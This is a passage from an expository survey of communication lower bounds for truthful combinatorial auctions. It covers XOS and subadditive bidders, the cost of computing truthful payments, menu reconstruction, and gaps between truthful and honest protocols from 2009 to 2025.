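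No single allocation can achieve more than 179m/240 both when copy 1 is special and when copy 2 is. Suppose one did. When copy 1 is special, the allocation's welfare must come from one of Alice's clauses and one of Bob's, both belonging to copy 1, and likewise for copy 2. Pairing Alice's clause from each copy with Bob's from the other leaves all four clauses with the same items as before, so the total is unchanged and at least one of the new pairs must be worth more than 179m/240. But no pair of clauses from different copies covers that many items. A referee who finds an allocation above the threshold has therefore in effect learned which copy is special.

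### Why short messages cannot reveal the special copy

Each bidder has a numbered list of N positions, where N grows exponentially with m. Every position contains two candidate clauses, one from each copy, and a coin toss decides which one enters the bidder's valuation. At one hidden position, the candidates are special and both bidders' coins show the same result. That result determines which copy is special.

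Alice knows all her own coins, but to her every position is equally likely to be the hidden one. A message of c bits can carry at most c bits of information about her N independent coins, so on average at most c/N bits about each, and she cannot concentrate on the coin that matters. The same is true of Bob.

If Alice and Bob send c bits in total, Assadi and colleagues show that the referee can identify the special copy with probability at most about

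1/2 + √(2c/N).

This holds even if the referee also learns the hidden position and all the candidate clauses. With a trillion positions and a million bits of communication, the probability is about 0.5014, barely better than a guess. The referee can do noticeably better only if the length of the messages is comparable to N.

Combined with the reduction, this proves that a deterministic truthful auction for two XOS bidders needs exponential communication to guarantee more than

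3/4 − 1/240 = 179/240 ≈ 0.7458

of the optimum. Without incentives, polynomial communication is enough for 3/4. This was the first proof, for any class of valuations, that truthfulness lowers the welfare bidders can reach with polynomial communication. It also gave the first such gap for auctions that use demand queries, because a bidder can answer each of them with m bits.

The proven gap is less than half a percentage point. Better block sizes would widen it only slightly, lowering the limit from about 0.7458 to 0.7456. The theorem is also asymptotic. The printed proof rules out a guarantee of 179/240 + ε only when there are more than 10^10/ε² items, which is at least 5.76 × 10^14 for any guarantee below 3/4.

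The true gap may be much larger. In 2017 nobody knew a truthful mechanism with polynomial communication that guaranteed more than 1/2 of the optimal welfare for two XOS bidders. Qiu has since found a randomised one that guarantees about 0.618, but only for submodular bidders.

### How far the bound covers randomised auctions

The theorem extends to universally truthful mechanisms, ruling out any that use few bits and, on every input, achieve more than 179/240 of the optimum with probability noticeably above 1/2.

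The bound does not rule out high average welfare. A mechanism that achieved 90% of the optimum half the time and 60% otherwise would average 75% without violating the bound. In the hard example, if the referee gives Alice a regular clause from copy 1, welfare is about 0.767m when copy 1 is special and 0.746m when copy 2 is. The average is about 0.756m, above 0.75m, although the referee has learned nothing about which copy is special. This is consistent with the randomised protocol of Braverman and colleagues, which guarantees 3/4 on average for binary XOS valuations. Simultaneous protocols therefore cannot show a gap in expected welfare for binary XOS bidders.

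The theorem does not cover mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation, since the bound on tax(A) fails for them.

### Why the method stops at two bidders

With three bidders, Bob's menu depends on both Alice's and Carol's valuations, so neither can send the menu's index alone. They can find the index through menu reconstruction, but this requires them to interact, so the protocol is no longer simultaneous.

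The lower bound of 179/240 itself still holds for three XOS bidders, because Carol might have no use for any item. It just no longer shows a gap. For n XOS bidders, the best guarantee with polynomial communication and no concern for incentives is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n,

the chance that at least one of n bidders wants an item if each wants it independently with probability 1/n. This is 3/4 for two bidders but only 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 0.704, for three. Ron and colleagues print 18/27, which appears to be a slip and does not affect their argument. Either way, three bidders cannot reach 179/240 even if they all cooperate.

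A stronger bound for two bidders would not establish a gap for three or more. Two XOS bidders can reach nearly 23/32 with simultaneous messages, so no impossibility result for such protocols can rule out ratios below about 0.719. That is already more than any protocol can guarantee for three bidders, and the best guarantee falls further as n grows, towards 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632. Ron and colleagues later had to analyse the menus directly and use a different class of valuations to find a gap for three bidders.

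## 2009 to 2021: The communication cost of computing payments

Designers of truthful mechanisms usually start by choosing a rule f that determines who gets what. They check that some payments make f truthful, and work out the payments later. In many settings a simple test shows whether such payments exist. If they do, they are unique up to an amount for each bidder that depends only on the others' valuations. Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, asked how many extra bits the bidders must communicate to find the payments.

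For an allocation rule f, let cc(f) be the number of bits that honest bidders must communicate to compute the allocation alone. Let cc_IC(f), where IC stands for "incentive compatible", be the fewest bits with which a truthful mechanism using f can compute both the allocation and the payments.

### A three-bit auction that no payments can make truthful

Suppose Alice values an item at 1, 2, 3 or 4, Bob values it at any amount from 0 to 5, and it should go to whoever values it more. Alice can announce her value in two bits, and Bob can reply with the winner in one. If Bob wins, he can pay the value Alice announced, so his payment requires no further communication.

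The problem is Alice's payment, which can depend only on her announcement and on who won, because Bob never reveals his value. By the taxation principle, her announcement cannot change what she pays for a given result, so she must face one fixed price p for the item. If p is at most 2.50, Alice gains by announcing 4 when her value is 3 and Bob's is 3.50. If p is higher, Alice would win at a loss when her value is 2 and Bob's is 1.50, so she gains by announcing 1.

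Fadel and Segal found that no other three-bit protocol works either. Five bits are enough if Bob announces, without waiting for Alice, how many of her four possible values he would beat. If he would beat 1 and 2 but not 3, her price can be 2.50.

The same idea gives a general upper bound. A protocol of b bits is a tree with at most 2^b − 1 points at which somebody sends a bit. Each bidder can announce in advance what they would send at every one of their points, and the auctioneer can then trace the conversation. To set the payments, the auctioneer fixes one stand-in valuation for each possible announcement and charges what f would require if the stand-ins were the true valuations. Alice cannot change the other bidders' stand-ins, so she faces a fixed menu. The allocation is the same as it would be if the others really had their stand-in valuations, so honesty brings her a favourite from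 that menu. Therefore

cc_IC(f) ≤ 2^cc(f) − 1.

This bound concerns the worst case. In an earlier version of the paper, Fadel and Segal showed that the average amount of communication can behave very differently. If two bidders' values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the bidders can compare their values one binary digit at a time. Each round uses two bits and has an even chance of revealing the higher value, so finding the winner takes four bits on average. But a truthful auction has to charge the winner the loser's exact value, which can have infinitely many digits.

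Fadel and Segal also studied Bayesian mechanisms, in which honesty only has to be best on average given a bidder's beliefs about the others. They proved that the cost can be exponential there too, but for a different reason. Suppose a manager wants one of 1,024 results, and an expert knows which of 1,024 actions produces each one. If the expert is honest, the manager can state the goal and the expert can name the action, which takes 20 bits in total. A selfish expert who knows the goal would name whichever action they like best, so they have to reveal almost everything they know before hearing the goal. A full description of which action produces each result takes about 8,770 bits.

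Hiding information from bidders does not help an ex-post truthful mechanism, because honesty must be optimal even for a bidder who knows everything. The only extra communication such a mechanism needs is for computing the payments. Fadel and Segal could prove only that this sometimes takes one extra bit, and they left open whether it could ever approach their exponential upper bound.

### Thresholds that cost more than the winners

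Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2008), in *Informational Overhead of Incentive Compatibility*, studied settings in which each participant either wins or loses, and their type is a single number, the value they place on winning. Truthful payments exist exactly when raising a winner's value never makes them lose. If losers pay nothing, each winner must pay their threshold, the lowest value at which they would still have won.

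For example, suppose a town will build a bridge if Alice's and Bob's values for it add up to at least 100. Alice announces 70, and Bob, whose value is 50, replies that the town should build. Everyone can now work out that Bob's threshold is 100 − 70 = 30. Alice's is 100 − 50 = 50, but she cannot know this until Bob announces his value. With values of k bits, the decision takes at most k + 1 bits, while the decision and payments together can take at least 2k − 1.

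Babaioff and colleagues proved that the ratio stays at about 3 or less as more people are added to the bridge problem. The ratio is also at most 3 for selling one item to the highest bidder, because the bidders can repeat the protocol without the winner to find the second-highest bidder, who then announces their value.

To get a ratio close to n, the number of participants, Babaioff and colleagues arranged the participants in a circle, each with a value between 0 and 1. If everyone has a value of at least 1/2, everyone wins. If exactly one person has a value below 1/2, everyone else loses, and that person wins only if their value is at least their right-hand neighbour's value minus 1/2. If two or more people have values below 1/2, everyone loses.

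Suppose three people have values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Each sends one bit to say that their value is at least 1/2, and they all win. But their thresholds are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, which together reveal all three values. With ten people and 1,000-bit values, finding the winners takes at most 1,011 bits of communication, while finding the payments takes at least 9,990.

This gap depends on the assumption that losers pay nothing. Suppose instead that winners pay nothing, and a loser receives their threshold as compensation if a higher value would have let them win. Honesty is still optimal, because each person wins exactly when winning is worth at least the compensation. Only someone who is alone below 1/2 can be owed compensation, and their neighbour has already announced a value to settle whether that person wins. The bits that determine the winners therefore determine these payments too. Babaioff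 and colleagues left open whether a similar gap could exist without the assumption.

### Too many possible payments

Dobzinski and Ron answered both questions in 2021 by constructing rules for which cc_IC(f) is exponential in cc(f), regardless of what losers pay. Another team independently reached a similar result at about the same time.

In Dobzinski and Ron's first construction, Alice receives one of several levels of a service. Level i is worth r·w(i) to her, where r is her private number and the weights w(i) are public. Bob does not care which level she gets, but his valuation determines a schedule that assigns a level to every r, and the level never falls as r rises. Alice announces r, rounded down, and Bob replies with her level.

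If level 0 is free, the schedule determines every other price. When Alice moves up a level at r = t, she must be indifferent between the two levels at that value of r, so the price must rise by t times the increase in weight. For example, if three levels have weights 0, 1 and 10, and r runs from 0 to 3, three schedules use every level.

| Levels at r = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Price of level 1 | Price of level 2 |
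|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 + 3 × 9 = 29 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 + 3 × 9 = 28 |
| 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 |

An Alice with r = 3 always gets level 2, but her payment reveals Bob's whole schedule.

The full construction has 2^k + 1 levels and 2^(k+1) rounded values of r. Dobzinski and Ron make the weights grow so fast that no two schedules give the top level the same price. With k = 20, Alice and Bob can find her level with 42 bits. But there are more than 2^2,097,140 schedules, so computing her payment takes over two million bits if level 0 is free. If level 0 is not free, the mechanism still needs at least half as many bits, because Alice and Bob could run it twice, once with r set to 0, and subtract one payment from the other to get what she would pay if level 0 were free.

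With only two participants, a huge number of possible payments is the only thing that can make payments expensive. Once they know the outcome, each knows the other's price and can send its number on a public list. If P is the largest number of prices that any one outcome can have, then

cc_IC(f) ≤ cc(f) + 2 log₂ P.

The construction uses very large numbers to produce so many prices. With k = 20, the largest weight has about 1.7 billion binary digits. If all values are integers of at most q bits, the mechanism can round every price down to an integer without giving anyone a reason to lie, because the differences between values are also integers. Each price then takes at most q bits, so with two participants, computing the payments adds at most 2q bits of communication.

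### A payment that depends on a disjointness problem

Dobzinski and Ron's second proof uses few possible payments but adds a third participant. Bob and Carol each hold a string of k bits, numbered from 0, and do not care about the outcome. Alice has a private number r between 0 and k − 1, and she values level i at r·i. Let j be r rounded down. Alice gets level j + 1 if both strings have a 1 in position j, and level j otherwise.

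To find the outcome, Alice announces j, and Bob and Carol each reply with one bit, but her payment also depends on all the earlier positions. If the strings share a 1 in an earlier position, Alice could have received a better level by reporting a smaller r, so the mechanism must charge her less to keep her truthful. For example, suppose k = 4, r = 3 and the strings do not share a 1 in position 3. Alice gets level 3, worth 9 to her, and pays 6 if the strings share no 1s, 5 if they share one, 4 if two and 3 if three.

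Computing Alice's payment therefore solves set disjointness. With k = 1,024, the outcome takes 12 bits of communication, but a truthful mechanism needs at least 512. Each level has at most 2,050 possible prices, so Bob could send Alice's price in 12 bits if he knew it. But the price depends on both his string and Carol's, and each of them knows only their own.

### Multi-unit auctions

Dobzinski and Ron acknowledge that neither of these rules resembles anything an auctioneer would want, so they turned the first into a welfare-maximising auction of m = 2^k identical items. Level i now gives Alice i items and Bob the rest. Bob's value for i items is the price of m items on Alice's original menu minus the price of m − i items. This makes Alice's VCG prices equal to her original prices, so maximising welfare leads to the original rule. Honest bidders can find an optimal allocation with order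 log m bits, but every truthful mechanism that finds one needs at least order m bits.

Dobzinski and Ron describe this as the second auction setting in which truthfulness reduces the welfare achievable with limited communication, after auctions with two XOS bidders. Here the allocation is easy to find, and only the payments are hard to compute. The gap is exponential in log m, a common measure for communication when items are identical. By the standard for combinatorial auctions, which allows any polynomial in m, both amounts of communication would count as low.

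The auction also relies on the enormous values of the first construction. Fadel and Segal had shown that if values have q bits, payments add at most nq bits to any rule that maximises welfare. Once the allocation is found, each bidder reports their value for it, and the auctioneer pays each of them the sum of the others' values. In the multi-unit auction, q is larger than m, so this method saves no communication. It also requires the auctioneer to pay the bidders. Babaioff and colleagues show that if every bidder might value everything at 0, at most (n + 1)·cc(f) + nq bits are needed without such payments.

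### Payments that are right on average

Random payments avoid the exponential cost. Roger Myerson's payment formula from 1981 gives Alice's price in the service example as

r·w(f(r)) − ∫₀^r w(f(z)) dz,

where f(z) is the level she would get if her number were z. The integral is expensive because it depends on Bob's whole schedule, but a single random sample gives the right value on average. Someone draws z uniformly between 0 and r, the others run f again as if Alice's number were z, and she pays r·w(f(r)) − r·w(f(z)).

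If Alice has r = 3, she gets level 2 under the first schedule in the table, which is worth 30 to her. If z is below 2, f(z) is level 0 and she pays 30. Otherwise, f(z) is level 1 and she pays 27. Her average payment is (30 + 30 + 27)/3 = 29, the exact price. Alice must not draw z herself, because she could choose a value that lowers her payment.

This method needs one extra run of f for each participant, so a mechanism that is truthful in expectation needs at most (n + 1)·cc(f) bits. In the example with k = 20, that is 126 bits instead of more than a million. If r is too long to announce, the participants can replace it with an agreed number that leads to the same transcript. Both numbers give the same outcome, and therefore the same correct payment.

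The method assumes that participants are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit. If Alice has r = 3 and reports it honestly, her profit is 0 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3, for an average of 1. If she claims that r = 2, she gets level 1, which is worth 3 to her, and always pays 2, so her profit is always 1. A risk-neutral Alice therefore gains nothing by lying, but if she is even slightly risk-averse, she would rather lie and be sure of the 1.

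Dobzinski and Ron extended the method to valuations made up of many numbers, as long as the domain is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible. They first shift the valuations so that one of them is 0 everywhere. To compute the payment for a valuation v, they run f again with every value in v multiplied by the same random number t between 0 and 1, and charge v(f(v)) − v(f(tv)). General, subadditive, XOS and submodular valuations all form convex domains if values can be any non-negative real numbers. Gross substitutes valuations do not, but the method still works for them because multiplying one by t gives another gross substitutes valuation.

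### When exact payments are cheap

Exact payments can also be computed without too much communication when each participant either wins or loses. Different thresholds need different transcripts, because otherwise, by the exchange property, somebody could win with a value below their threshold. Each participant therefore has at most 2^cc(f) possible thresholds, and a binary search can find the right one with about cc(f) runs of f. The total for all n participants is of order n·cc(f)² bits. If f takes 20 bits, finding each threshold takes about 20 runs, or 400 bits.

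When there are more than two possible outcomes, the search has to find the threshold for each one. For any single-parameter rule with K outcomes, Dobzinski and Ron's bound is of order n·K·cc(f)². The factor K cannot be dropped, because the number of outcomes in both of their exponential examples is exponential in cc(f).

If valuations consist of many numbers but f still determines the payments up to a constant, computing the payments takes communication polynomial in n, K and cc(f). The proof first shows that a short certificate can establish a price. Each type of Alice's that receives outcome a limits how much more a can cost than another outcome b. About K² well-chosen types, one for each ordered pair of outcomes, determine all the relevant prices. The certificate names a transcript for each type, which takes cc(f) bits per transcript. To find the price without being given a certificate,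 the participants use a search based on disjointness with a single intersection, as in menu reconstruction.

The bound is useful for choosing among a few public projects, for example. In a combinatorial auction, K is the number of allocations, which is exponential in m, so the bound does not guarantee that payments can be computed with little communication.

### Why the menu theorem still holds

Dobzinski and Ron showed that computing a single payment can require exponentially more communication than computing the allocation. This seems to conflict with Dobzinski's 2016 theory, in which price(A) ≤ cc(A) and, for general valuations, finding the menus of an auction that uses little communication also takes little communication.

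The 2016 theorem starts from a complete mechanism A, and cc(A) already includes the communication needed to compute the payment for the bundle each bidder wins. It implies that finding the prices of all the other bundles as well is not much harder. Dobzinski and Ron start from f alone, and cc(f) doesn't cover payments. The exponential jump is between cc(f) and cc(A), so it occurs even without finding the rest of the menu.

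In the service example with k = 20, cc(f) is at most 42, while cc(A) is more than a million for any truthful mechanism A that implements f. Bob can identify Alice's entire menu by sending the number of his schedule, which takes 2,097,141 bits. This is exponentially more than cc(f), but only about twice the lower bound on cc(A).

The distinction matters because a lower bound from counting menus applies to cc(A), not to cc(f). With two bidders whose values have polynomial length, the two are close, since payments add at most 2q bits. With three or more bidders, an auction could have many menus and still have an allocation rule that takes little communication to compute. In a convex domain, random payments would then make that rule truthful in expectation, using at most n + 1 times the communication needed for the allocation alone.

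## 2024 to 2025: Lower bounds for three or more bidders

The reduction to simultaneous messages works only for two bidders, so in 2024 Ron and colleagues worked with the menus directly. They used menu reconstruction in reverse. If two bidders need exponential communication to find the third bidder's menu, then running the auction must also take exponential communication.

This idea also applies to three bidders who can each be either subadditive or single-minded. In that setting, a deterministic truthful auction needs exponential communication to guarantee more than (√3 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.366 of the optimum. If the bidders follow instructions, polynomial communication is enough to reach 1/2. The gap is more than 13 percentage points, compared with less than half a percentage point for two XOS bidders.

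A protocol that ignores incentives can reach 1/2 as follows. The single-minded bidders first announce the bundles they want and their values. For each group of these bidders whose bundles do not overlap, the auctioneer reserves their bundles and divides the remaining items among the subadditive bidders, using a protocol by Uriel Feige that guarantees half of what they could get. The optimal allocation serves one of these groups, so the best of the resulting allocations is worth at least half the optimum. There are at most eight groups with three bidders and at most 2^n with n bidders, which is still polynomial in m if n is of order log m.

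### Where 0.366 comes from

Suppose Alice is single-minded and wants bundle S, while Bob and Carol are subadditive. Let c be the most that Bob and Carol could get from all the items, and let p be the price that Alice faces for S. The auction can go wrong in two ways:

- Alice values S at slightly more than p and buys it. If Bob and Carol have no use for the remaining items, welfare is only about p, when it could have been c.
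- Alice values S at slightly less than p and does not buy it. If Bob and Carol could have obtained c from the other items alone, the optimum is about c + p. But two subadditive bidders may be unable to find a good division with few bits, so welfare may be only c/2.

A higher price improves the first ratio, p/c, and worsens the second, (c/2)/(c + p). The best price makes them equal. Writing x for p/c gives

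x = 1/(2(1 + x)), or 2x² + 2x − 1 = 0,

so x = (√3 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.366. If c is 100, the best price is 36.6, and welfare may be 36.6 out of 100 or 50 out of 136.6.

This is only intuition, because Bob and Carol could talk before setting the price. If they knew which bundle Alice wanted, they could easily check whether the remaining items were any use to them. The taxation principle makes this harder, because Alice's menu cannot depend on what she wants. The menu must therefore have a suitable price for every bundle she might ask for, and there can be exponentially many.

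### Valuations that hide a good division

Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate*, proved that two subadditive bidders need exponential communication to do noticeably better than half the optimum, even if they are honest and can toss coins. Each of their valuations starts from a list of sets of items such that covering all the items takes at least ℓ of the sets, where ℓ is an even number. If the smallest number of listed sets that cover a bundle is q, and q is less than ℓ/2, the bundle is worth q and its complement is worth ℓ − q. All other bundles are worth ℓ/2. This rule always gives a subadditive valuation, and for every bundle S,

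v(S) + v(M∖S) = ℓ.

If Bob and Carol have the same valuation, every way of dividing all the items between them is therefore worth exactly ℓ. But if Bob's list contains a set G and Carol's contains the complement of G, then Bob values the complement at ℓ − 1 and Carol values G at ℓ − 1, so giving them those sets yields a welfare of 2ℓ − 2. With ℓ = 20, the best welfare is 20 if their valuations are the same and 38 if their lists differ in this way.

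A bidder can build a list by independently choosing either the set or its complement for each of exponentially many sets. These choices form an exponentially long string of bits. If an auction guaranteed much more than half the optimum, Bob and Carol could use its outcome to determine whether their strings were equal. A deterministic protocol for testing equality must communicate at least as many bits as each string contains.

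Shared random bits make equality easy to check, so Ezra and colleagues changed the construction for randomised protocols. They added a random item to each set, so that Bob's and Carol's lists could be nearly the same without matching exactly. Telling such lists apart from lists with a nearly opposite pair takes exponential communication, even with random bits. The resulting bound rules out guarantees above 1/2 + 6/log₂ m. This bound is close to exact, since Ezra and colleagues also found a polynomial protocol that beats 1/2 by order 1/log m.

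### A first proof and its gap

Ron and colleagues first present a simpler, flawed proof that contains most of the ideas in their real one. It uses K partitions of the items into four cells, where K is exponential in m. In each partition, a bidder has a favourite cell worth ℓ − 1, while the other three cells together are worth only 1. The favourite in each partition can be chosen independently, so there are 4^K valuations.

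Suppose the valuations v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ favour cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the same partition, and Alice faces the same menu whether Bob and Carol hold v₁ and v₂ or v₃ and v₄. Suppose also that she wants cells 1 and 2 together and values the pair at (√3 − 1)ℓ, or about 0.732ℓ.

| Alice's decision | Bob's and Carol's valuations | Welfare | Possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys | v₁ and v₂ | At most 0.732ℓ + 2 | 2ℓ − 2 |
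| She does not buy | v₃ and v₄ | At most ℓ, according to the flawed proof | 2.732ℓ − 2 |

Both ratios approach 0.366 as ℓ grows. An auction that does better would therefore have to give Alice different menus for the two pairs.

A counting argument would then show that finding her menu takes exponential communication. There are 4^K cases in which Bob and Carol hold the same valuation. If four of these cases had the same transcript but four different favourite cells in some partition, the exchange property would give that transcript to the pairs (v₁, v₂) and (v₃, v₄) too, and Alice's menu would be the same for both pairs. So the valuations that lead to any one transcript use at most three of the four cells in each partition, and there are at most 3^K of them. The protocol therefore needs at least (4/3)^K transcripts, or about 0.415K bits.

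The counting is correct, but the second row of the table is wrong. Ezra and colleagues showed that a protocol with few bits must do badly on some pair of valuations, which need not be v₃ and v₄. Here the bundle Alice wants identifies the partition, so Bob and Carol can each name their favourite cell in it with two bits and get 2ℓ − 2. Ron and colleagues do not know whether a truthful auction could use this information well enough to beat 0.366 on all of these valuations.

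### Hiding the division a second time

The real proof uses two layers of sets so that Alice's hint is no longer enough. The first layer contains k sets G₁, …, G_k, where k is exponential in roughly √m. For each Gᵢ, a bidder has one bit that determines whether almost all its value lies inside or outside the set. The second layer contains k ways to split each side in two, and another k bits determine which half the bidder favours in each split. A favoured half is worth ℓ − 1. Even if Bob and Carol know which Gᵢ matters and that they both want items inside it, they must still find a split in which they favour different halves. This is as hard as checking whether two k-bit strings are equal.

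Alice wants everything outside some Gᵢ, at a value of either 0.732ℓ or 0.732ℓ + 1. Let v₁ and v₂ have their value outside Gᵢ, and let v₃ and v₄ have theirs inside it. Each pair favours different halves in some split. If Alice faces the same menu with both pairs, there are again two cases:

- The price is at most 0.732ℓ. Alice buys if she has the higher value. If Bob and Carol hold v₁ and v₂, they value the remaining items at 1 each, so welfare is at most 0.732ℓ + 3 when 2ℓ − 2 is possible.
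- The price is higher. Alice does not buy if she has the lower value. If Bob and Carol both hold v₃, they can get at most ℓ between them, and the same is true if they both hold v₄. Suppose these two cases have the same transcript, including a final report of the welfare. By the exchange property, Bob with v₃ and Carol with v₄ produce this transcript too, so their welfare is also at most ℓ, when about 2.732ℓ is possible.

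The second case replaces the flawed step. It derives the low welfare of v₃ and v₄ from two cases in which high welfare is impossible, instead of assuming that v₃ and v₄ are hard to serve.

A good auction must avoid every such combination. If running it and reporting the welfare takes fewer than k bits, there are too few transcripts to separate all 2^k strings in the second layer. For each Gᵢ, a bidder's bits can take 2^(k+1) combinations, and the proof shows that at most three quarters of them can occur with any one transcript of the protocol that finds Alice's menu. Over all k sets, that protocol needs at least (4/3)^k transcripts, or about 0.415k bits. So either the auction itself uses about k bits, or finding the menu takes exponential communication, in which case menu reconstruction again implies that the auction does too.

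The exact theorem rules out guarantees above 0.366 + 12/log₂ m. This bound falls below 1/2 only when there are at least about 10^27 items, so the result is about how communication grows, not about auctions of a realistic size. The theorem also covers only deterministic auctions, because shared random bits would make the equality problem in the second layer easy.

Alice is single-minded in the hard cases, but the auction must also be truthful when her valuation is subadditive, because the link between menus and communication requires rich valuations. The theorem therefore does not apply if everyone knows in advance which bidder is single-minded.

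For three bidders, a second-price auction for the whole bundle guarantees 1/3 of the optimal welfare. The best guarantee that a deterministic truthful mechanism can achieve with polynomial communication is therefore between 1/3 and 0.366.

### Two bidders who may be single-minded

Ron and colleagues found a larger gap for two bidders who can each be either XOS or single-minded than for XOS bidders alone. Without incentives, polynomial communication still guarantees 3/4 of the optimal welfare, but a deterministic truthful auction needs exponential communication to do noticeably better than (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

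The first proof works by counting menus. Bob has a binary XOS valuation, which can be built from any combination of clauses on an exponentially long public list. With a billion items, each clause contains a million items, any two clauses share at most 2,000, and the list has more than 10^72 clauses. Alice wants all the items outside one particular clause H and values that set at about 618,000.

Suppose two of Bob's valuations create the same menu for Alice, but only one of them contains H. If Alice buys, the Bob without H gets at most 2,000 from the items she leaves, so welfare is about 620,000 when a million is possible. If she does not buy, the Bob with H gets a million, but serving both bidders would yield about 1,618,000. If x is Alice's value in millions, the two ratios are equal when x = 1/(1 + x), which gives x ≈ 0.618. An auction that achieves a better ratio must therefore create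 a different menu for each of Bob's valuations. The taxation complexity is then at least the number of clauses on the public list, and the communication must be exponential as well.

The second proof uses simultaneous messages. If Bob sent the same message for two valuations, the referee would give Alice the same bundle in both cases, and the same calculation would apply. Bob therefore needs a different message for each valuation.

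No argument about simultaneous messages can lower the 0.618 ratio for a single-minded Alice and an XOS Bob. Bob can report his value for all the items, and the referee can then serve Alice if her value is at least 0.618 times his and otherwise give Bob everything. In the first case, Alice's value alone is at least 0.618 of Bob's maximum. In the second, Bob's value is at least 1/1.618 ≈ 0.618 of their combined values.

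The two-bidder bound also gives a gap for three bidders. The 0.618 limit on truthful auctions still holds because the third bidder might want nothing, while three honest bidders can reach 19/27 ≈ 0.704. Adding a second XOS bidder does not lower the limit below 0.618, at least with this construction. Bob's and Carol's clauses must be small to leave them little of value when Alice buys, but large to make dividing the items between them difficult. Subadditive valuations avoid this conflict, which is why Ron and colleagues used them for the 0.366 bound.

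Single-minded bidders also limit the prices that a good two-bidder auction can charge. Suppose a truthful auction guarantees a fraction α of the optimum, and let v be the other bidder's valuation. A single-minded bidder who wants S must win if their value is high enough that every allocation without S falls short of the guarantee, and must lose if it is low enough that allocating S to them falls short. Up to an arbitrarily small amount, the price of S therefore lies between

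αv(M) − v(M∖S) and v(M)/α − v(M∖S).

In the earlier two-item example, Bob's VCG price for item a is 4 − 2 = 2. An auction with a 90% guarantee must charge between 1.60 and about 2.44, while one with a 50% guarantee could charge anything from 0 to 6. As the guarantee α approaches 1, the prices approach the VCG prices.

### Many bidders with short valuations

Qiu and colleagues showed in December 2025 that adding many single-minded bidders increases the communication that honest bidders need, even though each single-minded bidder can describe their whole valuation in a few bits. With so many, trying every group of them is no longer practical, and no other method fully replaces that search.

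With many subadditive bidders and many single-minded ones, the best approximation factor for polynomial communication is 3, compared with 2 for subadditive bidders alone. A simple protocol achieves this factor. The auctioneer finds the best allocation to the single-minded bidders, whose valuations have short descriptions, uses Feige's protocol to find an allocation to the subadditive bidders, and picks the better of the two. If the single-minded bidders contribute a share s of the optimal welfare, the protocol guarantees a share of at least the larger of s and (1 − s)/2, which is never less than 1/3.

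With many XOS bidders, the factor rises from e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 to 2. To show this, Qiu and colleagues arrange the items in a grid, where each XOS bidder wants only items from its own row and each single-minded bidder wants all of its own column. Each XOS bidder has an exponentially long list of sets of columns, and its value is the largest number of items it receives from any one set on the list.

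For example, suppose there are 1,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Each set on the XOS bidders' lists contains 1,000 columns, and each single-minded bidder values their column at 100. If one set appears on every XOS bidder's list, the auctioneer can give the XOS bidders those 1,000 columns and sell the other 9,000 whole to single-minded bidders. The table compares this with the case where the columns have no special relation to the lists.

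| Columns for the XOS bidders | XOS value | Single-minded value | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 shared columns | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 1,900,000 |
| 1,000 unrelated columns | About 100,000 | 900,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| Half of all the columns | About 500,000 | 500,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| All the columns | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

To find the shared set, the bidders must solve a disjointness problem on exponentially long lists. Without that set, the single-minded bidders lose about as much from every column as the XOS bidders gain. As the grid grows and the column sets become a smaller fraction of it, the ratio approaches 2. The XOS bidders never compete with one another, since each has a separate row. The problem is hard because the single-minded bidders lose value when the XOS bidders use different columns.

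A matching protocol combines all the bidders with short valuations into one bidder and solves a version of the problem in which bidders can hold fractions of bundles. It then draws a bundle for each bidder and resolves conflicts at random. A single coin toss decides whether the combined bidder keeps its whole bundle, so single-minded bidders never receive only part of what they want, which would be worthless to them. Each XOS bidder keeps each item in its bundle with probability at least 1/2, which preserves at least half of the bundle's value on average.

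For subadditive bidders, each cell of the grid becomes a group of items, and every column contains a hard division problem. The optimum is worth almost 3 units, 2 from the subadditive bidders and 1 from the single-minded ones, but a protocol that communicates few bits can get only about 1. It cannot find the right columns, and even if it gives every column to the subadditive bidders, it gets only half of their potential value.

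A protocol could also do well by serving just a few bidders in each column, since each subadditive bidder needs only a small fraction of the columns. The division problem must therefore remain hard for these smaller groups. Qiu and colleagues ensure this with random partitions that assign every bidder a share of the items. A bidder values any non-empty bundle at 1, or at 2 if it contains the bidder's share in some partition on the bidder's private list. If all the lists contain the same partition, everyone can get 2. If no two lists have a partition in common, any two bidders' shares overlap, so at most one bidder can get 2 and a group of t bidders can get at most t + 1 in total, instead of 2t. XOS valuations have no comparable property, which is why their factor is 2 and not 1 + 1.58.

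These results limit how far the three-bidder gap extends. A truthful guarantee of 0.366 corresponds to an approximation factor of 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73. With up to about log m bidders, honest bidders can achieve a factor of 2, so the gap remains. With polynomially many bidders, even honest bidders cannot beat a factor of about 3, so the truthful bound no longer implies any loss from incentives.

The number of bidders who might be subadditive matters more than the total number of bidders. With n possibly subadditive bidders and any polynomial number of single-minded ones, Qiu and colleagues' protocol achieves a factor of 3 − 2/n. For n = 7 this is about 2.71, slightly better than the 2.73 limit for truthful auctions, so truthfulness causes a loss when at most seven bidders can be subadditive and the rest are known to be single-minded. For n = 3, the protocol guarantees at least 3/7 ≈ 0.429 of the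 optimum if bidders are honest, while truthful auctions are limited to 0.366. Even with honest bidders, no protocol with polynomial communication can guarantee 1/2 in this case, because Qiu and colleagues proved that a factor of 2.06 already takes exponential communication when there are enough single-minded bidders.

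## 2021 to 2026: When honesty must be best whatever the others do

The lower bounds so far concern auctions that are truthful in the ex-post sense. In a dominant-strategy mechanism, honesty must also be the best strategy against bidders whose behaviour fits no valuation. An example is the bidder in the sequential second-price auction who answers a bid of 1 with 0.99 and any other bid with 1. Bidders could prevent such reactions by submitting their complete valuations simultaneously, but for rich valuations this takes exponential communication.

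### Two bidders can announce menus first

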